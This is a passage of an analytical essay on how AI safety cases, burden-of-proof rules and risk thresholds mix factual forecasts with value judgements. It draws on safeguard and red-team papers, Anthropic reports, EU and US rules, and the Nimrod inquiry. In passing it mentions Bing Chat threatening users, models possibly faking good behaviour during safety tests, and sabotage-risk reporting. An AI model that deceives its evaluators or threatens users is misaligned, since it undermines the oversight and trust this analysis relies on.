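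AI safety researchers have run into this problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model with highly uncertain parameters to estimate how much an AI model would help attackers. The paper notes that conservative choices are one way to handle this uncertainty, but that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

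The caution also multiplies. If a risk estimate is the product of five numbers and a careful researcher doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times the best guess. A regulator who doesn't know this may then apply a strict threshold too, counting the same caution twice. Two teams could agree about every piece of evidence yet publish very different risk estimates because one of them chose more cautious numbers.

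Even research with no immediate use can have this problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which researchers used machine learning to predict people's life outcomes, with poor results. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective. The opposite error could lead governments to waste money on algorithms that harm people. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to definitions of AGI. If a definition will affect what companies build and what governments regulate, social and political values should influence the choice of definition. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" may therefore depend on a value judgement about how to define AGI, made before any estimate.

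What people want doesn't change the facts, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so researchers often have to choose which error to risk.

### Who has to prove what?

Some people think developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it, while others think critics should have to show that it is dangerous before anyone restricts it. In terms of the formula, this disagreement is close to a dispute about k.

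| Cost of a false assurance, relative to a false alarm (k) | Permit if the probability of safety is above | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 99% | Developers must show safety |
| 9 | 90% | Developers must show safety, less strictly |
| 1 | 50% | Neither side has the burden |
| 1/9 | 10% | Critics must show danger |

If the evidence puts the probability of safety at 70%, the first two rows lead to refusal and the last two to permission. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried forecasters each in effect put the burden of proof on the other side. But they were arguing about what to believe, and the formula doesn't cover that, because serious consequences of error are no reason to change a forecast.

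*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects recent statements in favour of a high standard of evidence for regulation. Members of Congress opposed a California bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI. A group of 17 researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

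Casper and colleagues object that this standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires. Companies disclose selectively, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, so a government that waits for measurements will neglect them. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, and they list 15 regulatory goals of this kind.

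The two positions are closer than they look. The 17 researchers asked for strong evidence before *highly committal* policy, and Casper and colleagues mostly defend policies that commit governments to much less. Suppose a licensing scheme costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 if a certain danger is real. It is worth having if the probability of the danger is above 10%. A reporting rule that costs 0.01 and would prevent a loss of only 1, by giving earlier warning, is worth having above 1%. At 5%, the same person should support the reporting rule and oppose the licensing scheme. The remaining dispute is partly factual, about how much the reporting rules would cost and what they would reveal.

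Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", which sounds like some recent statements about AI. This similarity is a good reason to be suspicious of an industry that asks for delay, but it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, since people would also ask for more evidence if a fear were groundless.

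A practical argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model and know most about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says governments should set the thresholds and developers should have to demonstrate safety. People can accept that developers should collect and pay for the evidence even if they disagree about how much of it is needed.

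However, safety is hard to demonstrate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. A 99.9% score matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Even a perfect record may prove little. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if every launch had a 28% chance of disaster.

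If 1,000 random tests of an AI model produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% by the same standard, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Attackers make this worse because they don't choose their prompts at random. Opponents of a strict burden of proof on developers can therefore argue, with some justification, that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would amount to a ban. Supporters can reply that developers have reason not to release a dangerous technology if nobody can show it is safe.

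International law does not obviously settle the matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists extinction from AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and concludes that the precautionary principle could in theory require regulation anyway. In the United States, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported in June that the government had shown it could and would stop a frontier model from spreading, but that there was no clear answer to who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

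In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures set how severe the harm must be, but such a rule also needs a minimum probability, because a model with a 1% chance of killing 51 people and one with a 60% chance could both be said to threaten more than 50 deaths.

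### When nobody can give a probability

The formula needs a value for q, but many people doubt that anybody has one for the largest risks from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate such estimates.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two levels of uncertainty. In the first, described by the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people can't even list all the events. An estimate built from a list of known dangers will therefore leave out any AI disaster that nobody has thought of.

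Cosmos Institute concludes that the debate over existential risk is best seen as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty. Opponents of early regulation, such as Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, think that nobody can predict AI's development well enough to write good rules now, and that bad rules are hard to remove. They would rather rely on liability law, standards bodies and experiments by individual states, and respond to specific harms as they appear.

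*Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* gives a similar diagnosis, based on the author's impressions from several years of reading. It lists disagreements about whether to trust detailed arguments or broad historical comparisons and how far to defer to experts, as well as the split over theoretical arguments that also divided the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration.

A small example shows why this is hard to classify. Take the rule B > pH with B = 1 and H = 100, so the tolerance threshold is 1%. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5% gets no answer from the rule, because the expected harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5. A cautious person could use the top of the range and refuse. Another could use the bottom and permit, on the grounds that governments should restrict people only when they are sure. A third could ignore probabilities and choose the option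 whose worst result is least bad, which means refusing. All three could agree about every observation and about how bad every outcome is.

The third approach is the minimax rule. In this example, following it would mean refusing the system even if the risk were one in a billion. Jeffrey criticised a version of the rule for treating nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He still thought that extreme caution was sometimes right, but that nobody had explained when.

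So part of this dispute is neither plainly factual nor plainly about values. No experiment can show that people should use the top of a range, although their values, in the form of their attitude to risk, will surely influence the choice. Other parts are open to evidence. Researchers can record how often long theoretical arguments about AI turn out to be right, and compare that with the accuracy of forecasts from historical trends. The results will come slowly, and mostly from questions less important than extinction.

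Precaution usually requires a probability too, so it doesn't avoid the problem. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about AI welfare. A common proposal is to protect any AI whose probability of being sentient is above some threshold. But researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness to look for, how to weigh them and whether they apply to machines. If nobody can say which side of the threshold a system is on, people can't use the rule to decide whether to protect it.

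### Alternatives to p(doom)

"P(doom)" is a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this number mixes up randomness with ignorance and proposes reporting two measures alongside it. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

If you have seen three of a die's six faces, and one has a star and two are blank, only one face certainly has a star. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is therefore 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you guess that the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects how much you don't know, which 1/3 alone doesn't show.

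Lohn applies this to forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, roughly where the two sides of the adversarial collaboration started. Each person divides 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is the share for it divided by the combined shares for and against.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
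| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned person | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this hypothetical case, the two people find the evidence for a catastrophe equally weak but disagree about how much evidence there is that things will go well. If a study asked them only for p(doom), its results would not show this, and they might end up arguing about the wrong thing. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Adding these questions would take almost no effort.

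The new numbers also have problems. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. One standard method of combining their views puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%. Another puts Belief at 3% and Plausibility at 32%. If the experts instead treat the rest as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

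The measures also don't settle whether to permit the system. With a tolerance threshold of 1%, both people in the table would permit it if they acted on Belief and refuse it if they acted on Plausibility. Whoever decides will be influenced by which number is published. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy.

### Experiments on moral and political bias

People can legitimately set a demanding standard of evidence because of their values, but that is different from their values changing what they think the evidence shows. Such changes may explain some of the correlation between economists' values and their estimates. Unlike surveys, experiments can show which came first.

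In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) had people read essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about its benefits or drawbacks, yet they changed what readers believed about both. In their other studies, people who thought an act was wrong in itself also tended to expect it to do less good and more harm. Something similar could happen with AI. Cosmos Institute describes accelerationists who see faster technology as a moral imperative, and that view could make them more inclined to believe it is safe. Someone who finds the idea of superintelligence repugnant could likewise be more inclined to believe it will probably kill everyone.

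In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients without it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, though the cream looks effective at first glance. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime.

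People did better on the gun version when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 45 percentage points among people who were good with numbers and 25 among those who were not. This suggested that people with this skill check the figures only when their first impression is unwelcome.

The part about skill has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI experts are more biased than other people because they are better at finding arguments. The political gap also may not come from wishful thinking, since someone with good reasons to believe that gun bans work might reasonably check a table more carefully if it seems to show the opposite.

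Expertise doesn't seem to remove bias either. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to nobody. Economists agreed significantly less when the mainstream name was missing or replaced, although 82% said people should judge a statement only by its content. The names affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as everyone else, and the size of the effect depended on the economists' politics. These findings suggest bias, although it can be sensible to trust a claim more because of who made it, particularly outside one's own field.

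Researchers could easily use these designs to study disputes about AI. They could attribute the same statement about biological risk to the head of an AI company, a safety campaigner or nobody. They could also label the same table of results as a trial of skin cream for some participants and a trial of AI regulation for others. Comparing Republicans with Democrats, and people who own shares in AI companies with people who don't, would show whether party or financial interest affects how people read the evidence.

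### Financial interests

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that sells it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write their own safety cases may try to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. For example, they might test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring out its most dangerous skills, and so draw a wrong conclusion from accurate results.

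Outside researchers may have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors who called for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. After publication, the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. Safety researchers also have an interest, since public concern about AI helps fund their work.

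Having a stake in a conclusion doesn't make an argument for it wrong, and people sometimes argue against their own interests. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. A cynic could answer that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more. His statement fits both explanations, so it is better to check the claim than to guess at motives, preferably by giving the model to testers with no stake in the result.

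## How a safety case should separate disputed predictions from disputed values

A safety case combines estimates of risk with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the company that wants to release the model usually writes it. A reader who rejects the conclusion should be able to tell whether they disagree with the estimates or the judgement.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in that and similar industries start the case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. A standard definition requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". How compelling it has to be depends on the reader's acceptance threshold, so even the definition leaves room for a value judgement.

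### A case built on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through the argument of a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Because of this danger, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work. These include training the model to refuse, identity checks, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, account bans, and cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards).

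To test them, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. An "uplift model" then turns the delay into an estimate of risk:

added harm per year = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage each successful attempt causes. The chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work is p₁(t) with the safeguarded model and p₀(t) without any such model, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

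In this model, safeguards only slow people down. Suppose an attacker sends five requests a day and needs answers to 50, which would take 10 days with an unrestricted AI. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 40 as they would have had on day 10 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up after three weeks would not reach that point.

The table sorts the main premises by type.

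| Premise | Type | Support in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The red team needed this long to get past the safeguards | Present fact | Test results |
| Novice attackers will be no better at it than the red team | Forecast | The red team's skills, pay and resources |
| Attackers will make a certain number of attempts a year | Forecast | Expert estimates |
| The model raises an attempt's chance of success | Causal | Expert estimates that draw on capability tests |
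| The developer will correct a risky deployment within a month | Forecast | The developer's own policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Forecast | The same policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |
| Added harm below the threshold is acceptable | Value judgement | None |

An outsider could check only the first row today. Seven of the outline's 20 pieces of evidence are wholly or partly expert assessment, including all the support for the uplift model's assumptions. A reader who distrusts those experts has little else to go on. The paper acknowledges this and states that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, though it says developers can make all of them conservative.

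Some factual claims also need a date. One step in the argument is that the model is not merely behaving well during tests. To support this step, the paper said in May 2025 that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer who reuses the template for a 2026 model has to check whether that is still true.

The paper leaves the threshold as a variable, T, and suggests that the developer convert a risk level such as "high" from its own safety framework into a number. That is reasonable for a template, but a real developer has to choose the number, and the outline doesn't require the developer to justify it. The unit is also undecided, since the paper offers expected deaths and financial damage as possible measures. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would be a disaster if harm is measured in financial damage, but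 it wouldn't count at all if harm is measured in deaths.

The threshold T also affects parts of the case that look purely technical. The paper acknowledges that its one-month deadline is arbitrary. It tests whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to rise above T, so a month is fast enough. If T were much lower, the same rise in risk would exceed it sooner, and a month might be too slow.

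### A case built on inability

The argument is simpler if the developer thinks its model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, shows how such an argument would work for hacking. The developer describes the ways an attacker could use the model, chooses proxy tasks for them, decides how to run the tests, and reports the results.

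The test results are facts about the present. The claim that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail to help in a real attack is causal, and it is usually the weakest step in the argument. The dispute over trials on paper and in the laboratory was largely about a causal claim of this kind. Another premise is a forecast that users won't find much better ways to draw out the model's abilities after its release.

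The template's main claim, that the model lacks capabilities that pose "unacceptable cyber risks", combines a factual claim with a value judgement that is easy to miss. One critic might reject it because the tests were too easy, while another might accept every test result and object that the developer tolerates too much risk. It would be clearer to claim separately that the model can't do certain things and that the remaining risk is tolerable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) partly does this by dividing its sketch of an inability case into capability "red lines" and testing whether the model crosses each one, but somebody still has to decide where to draw the lines. The paper also explicitly does not claim that a case like its sketch would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

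### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. Its policy at the time required these protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not yet for Opus 4.

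The protections, called AI Safety Level 3, are meant to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing the weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The measures against misuse cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and include classifiers that check requests and answers in real time.

This was a rule about burden of proof. Suppose leaving off protections that turn out to be necessary is 19 times as bad as adding needless ones. By the formula k/(k + 1), with k = 19, the company should leave them off only if it is more than 95% sure that the model doesn't need them. The 19 is only an illustration, because Anthropic didn't put a number on "sufficiently far" in its announcement. A high figure is easy to defend here because the protections added only moderate computing costs and occasionally blocked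 a legitimate question, and the company could remove them later if it found that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic's doubts led it to add protections but not to hold the model back. The company said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, so the release still depended on a claim about what Opus 4 could not do. Someone could have agreed with the company about every test result and still wanted it to delay the release until it had settled the open question.

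The decision also set a baseline, because the protections target help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". This is a stricter standard than a comparison with other companies' models, which might already give the same help. Anthropic also says in its report on the safeguards that it lets some users access models whose output these classifiers don't restrict. The safety case therefore needs another premise, that those users will not misuse the models or let anyone else do so.

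Ruling out dangerous capabilities has since become harder. In early 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised not to rely on those assessments alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. A strict burden of proof protects people less if the developer uses its own subjective judgement to decide whether it has met that burden.

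### Risk reports

Anthropic now writes regular risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers what the reports contain, what the company may redact, and how it selects outside reviewers.

One such report from Anthropic partly separates the types of premise by section. For the threat of new chemical and biological weapons, one part covers how people use the models and what the models can do now, which should be mostly present facts. Another covers the company's mitigations, where the claims are largely causal, and forecasts would naturally go in a part called "Looking forward". The "overall assessment of risk" is harder to label because it has to combine all of these. The report also discusses the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company. These benefits are part of B in the rule B > pH, and the company that estimates them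 also profits from the activity.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August 2026 report in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can see from these words that the estimate rose, but not whether they should worry. "Low" might satisfy a reader who rejects only yearly risks above one in a thousand, but alarm one who rejects any above one in a million.

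The same report disclosed that the classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people with access to those platforms generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. They were contractors, not the general public, so the added risk may have been small. But the premise that the safeguards will stay in place was false for part of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months. A regular count of requests that reached the model without passing a classifier would have been enough to discover this, without an expert forecast.

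### What Europe and the United States require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The code, as published in *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to develop, sell or use it.

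CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that each company chooses how much risk is acceptable. However, the company has to define its risk tiers in advance, and they must be measurable and based on what models can do. This stops a company from relaxing its standard after a disappointing test result, but not from choosing a lax one at the start. A tier based on capability is also only part of an estimate of risk, because it leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model.

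The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has its own rule about burden of proof. Appropriate measures must often match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Companies must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes, and reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months.

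The American commitments concentrate on checking. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
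- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

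European signatories therefore have to state a tolerance threshold, though they may choose it themselves. None of the four American layers requires one. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, as its designers intended, and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether 95% is enough. The minimum standards due in January might set one, but the companies will also write those standards.

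### Two reviewers

A small example shows what a case would have to contain for readers to locate their disagreement. Suppose a developer expects 100 serious misuse attempts a year and its safeguards fail in 5% of them. Reviewer A thinks the model gives decisive help in 10% of those failures, meaning that the attempt succeeds and would not have succeeded otherwise. Reviewer B thinks it does so in 1%. The number of added incidents a year is then

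A: 100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5

B: 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05

Both would accept up to 0.1 added incidents a year, or one every ten years. A therefore refuses the release and B permits it, although they hold the same values. They disagree about a causal claim, and the decision depends on whether the rate of decisive help is above or below 2%, the rate at which added incidents reach their shared limit (100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1).

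Testers can use the turning point to decide what to measure, but a figure as low as 2% is hard to measure. A trial needs a comparison group without the model. If 5% of that group would succeed, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point increase that A expects. Detecting a two-point increase with the same reliability would take about 2,200 people in each group, whereas the laboratory trial of novices had 153 people altogether. A feasible trial could therefore show that A's figure is too high, but not that the true figure is below 2%. The volunteers would also have to resemble the people who get past the safeguards, who are probably more skilled than the average attacker.

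The other inputs have turning points too.

| Input | Current estimate | Where A would change sides | Where B would change sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 100 | Below 20 | Above 200 |
| Safeguard failures | 5% | Below 1% | Above 10% |
| Decisive help, given a failure | A: 10%, B: 1% | Below 2% | Above 2% |

So the developer could instead improve the safeguards until they fail less than 1% of the time. A would then permit the release as well, whoever is right about decisive help. The failure rate is also easier to test, since 300 attempts without a failure would be fairly good evidence that it is below 1%, provided that the testers try as hard as real attackers to find new methods.

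Now suppose both reviewers accept the estimate of 0.05, but A's threshold is 0.01 and B's is still 0.1. They again reach opposite decisions, and confirming the estimate won't settle the dispute. A better safeguard could, because a failure rate below 1% would bring the total below 0.01, which satisfies both reviewers. If the developer can't achieve that, somebody has to choose between the thresholds.

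The reviewers should explain where their thresholds come from before treating this as a dispute over values. In the first section's notation, a threshold is B/H, the yearly benefit of the release divided by the harm from one incident. If one incident counts as a loss of 100, reviewer A's threshold of 0.01 implies that the release is worth 1 a year, and reviewer B's threshold of 0.1 implies 10. Perhaps reviewer B expects the model to speed up medical research and reviewer A doesn't. In that case they disagree about a forecast, which evidence could change.

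### What the case should record

A developer could put the main parts of this argument on one page. For the two reviewers, it might look like this.

| Premise | Type | Check again | What would refute it or change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards fail in 5% of tested attempts | Present fact | Monthly | A new red-team result |
| They will fail no more often against real attackers | Forecast | Monthly | A jailbreak that spreads online |
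| Attackers will make about 100 serious attempts | Forecast for 2027 | After six months | More than 100 detected attempts by July |
| Decisive help in 1% to 10% of failures | Causal | With each new model | A trial outside this range |
| 0.1 added incidents a year is acceptable | Value judgement | Yearly | A decision by the named owner, with published reasons |

Forecasts need dates because they are hard to refute without them. Someone could defend "Attackers will seldom use the model" after almost any number of incidents, whereas "about 100 attempts in 2027" can be proved wrong. Causal claims need dates because the model changes. A result about how much help one version gives may be weak evidence about its successor six months later.

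The last row needs a named person, or at least a named office, responsible for it, and that should not be whoever estimates the risk. Someone who controls both numbers can make any system pass by adjusting whichever attracts less attention. The threshold should also be set before its owner sees the results, as the European code requires. Who the owner should be is less clear. A company's board answers to its shareholders, while strangers bear most of the risk from misuse, which is a good argument for giving the job to a government. But a government needs some idea of the benefits to set a sensible threshold, and the company usually knows more about those. At a minimum, the developer should publish the threshold and the reasons for it so that other people can object.

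The case should also record dissent, because combining estimates can hide it. Suppose three reviewers agree with B's 0.05 and one agrees with A's 0.5. Their mean is about 0.16, above the threshold of 0.1, but their median is 0.05, below it, so whoever chooses between the mean and the median decides whether the model is released. A developer that printed only the median could truthfully call it the reviewers' central estimate, and the public would not learn that one of the four expected ten times as many incidents. It would be better to print all four figures, with a sentence from the dissenter on what evidence would change their mind.

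### Confidence in the argument

An estimate can be wrong because a number is wrong or because the argument behind it fails. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook tried to quantify the second kind of doubt by applying an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to an inability argument about hacking. They found confidence hard to quantify, but also found that trying to do so could improve the case.

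Confidence figures for a whole safety case are hard to produce because its premises are seldom independent. Suppose a case needs ten premises, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the premises were independent, the chance that all ten hold would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the same experts may have supplied several of them, and without knowing how the premises are related, reviewers can only say that the chance is between 50% and 95%. A developer who reports "60% confidence" has therefore assumed independence, which few people could defend. A 60% chance that the premises hold also doesn't mean a 40% chance that the system is dangerous, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad.

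Doubts of this kind can still change a decision. B expects 0.05 added incidents a year if the case is sound. Suppose B is 90% sure that it is, and would expect one incident a year if it isn't. B's overall estimate is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

which is above the threshold of 0.1. B should permit the release only if the chance that the case is sound is above about 95%. Most of the risk in this estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so another month spent refining the 0.05 would be mostly wasted.

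It would make more sense to look for defeaters, the assurance literature's term for specific reasons why a premise might be false or might not support the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues propose a way for developers to decide which to investigate first. In the example, a developer might start with anything that would make the safeguards fail for everybody at once, since that would do far more damage than a small error in the number of attempts.

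They also propose using language models to estimate confidence in individual premises by the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. If all the panellists are models, anyone can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But the models may share a bias, so their answers could be repeatable and still wrong. Such a panel is probably more useful for suggesting defeaters than for producing the final confidence estimate.

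### Value choices in technical premises

Labelling premises could make matters worse if readers trust the labels too much and stop looking for the choices that went into a premise a developer has marked "present fact".

The example case for misuse safeguards contains several such choices. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and a novice is defined as someone with little experience and less than $30,000. These definitions look technical and have good practical reasons behind them, but they also determine whose attacks count. Suppose B's estimate of 0.05 covers only novices, and trained groups also make five attempts a year. If the safeguards fail against these groups 20% of the time and the model's help is decisive in 10% of those failures, they add 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 incidents. The total is now 0.15, so B should refuse the release even though no measurement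 about novices has changed.

A sensible check is to recalculate the result with the alternative definition. If the decision stays the same, nobody needs to argue about the definition. If the decision changes, as it does here, the person responsible for the threshold should choose between the definitions after seeing both results. The same check works for "conservative" estimates if the developer shows the best guess next to the cautious figure.

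This won't catch everything, because people can redo the calculation only for the choices they notice. Outsiders with different priorities are more likely to notice the rest. For example, someone from a hospital shut down by ransomware might ask why a safety case about large-scale harm leaves out a thousand small attacks.

### False precision

Critics can also object, often correctly, that figures such as 0.05 incidents a year look like measurements but are mostly guesses. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 50 to 200, the failure rate from 2% to 10% and the rate of decisive help from 1% to 10%, the result could be anywhere from 0.01 to 2 incidents a year. The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, and the threshold is well within that range.

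Leaving out the numbers would not remove the uncertainty, though. A developer who writes that the added risk is "acceptably small" has made the same guesses and combined them with a threshold, but has shown neither. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* defends its uplift model similarly, arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

With a turning point, experts only have to judge which side of it the figure falls on. Reviewer B doesn't have to defend 1%, only the claim that the figure is below 2%. Someone who can't honestly say even that should leave the question open. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did with Opus 4, and the developer should say so instead of choosing a number near the middle of the range.

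Officials may still remember the number and forget the range. A developer could reduce this risk by including the condition in the conclusion: "We expect less than one added incident in ten years, provided that the model's help is decisive in under 2% of safeguard failures."

### The Nimrod inquiry

The most serious objection to safety cases comes from an accident. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems, which supported the fleet, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

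The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved and did not tell its customer how many. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough to use.

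An AI developer has at least as much reason to look for confirmation that its model is safe, because it has spent heavily on the model before anyone starts the safety case, and its competitors are about to release theirs. Labels and turning points help only if somebody wants to find the premise that fails. They would not have saved the Nimrod if nobody had looked properly at the fuel system.

A developer could give that job to a separate team, pay it for the defeaters it finds, and publish its report next to the safety case. Listing the unresolved hazards on the first page would also make it harder to do what BAE Systems did. Anthropic's disclosure of a lapse involving its classifiers is a modest sign that companies will sometimes report embarrassing facts, although the lapse had lasted eleven months.

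An independent auditor needs enough access to test the premises directly, and enough time to do it before the release. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for approving the work without examining it properly. The American companies that hire auditors this month could repeat that mistake, particularly if the auditors see only what the companies choose to show them or depend on those companies for their next contract.
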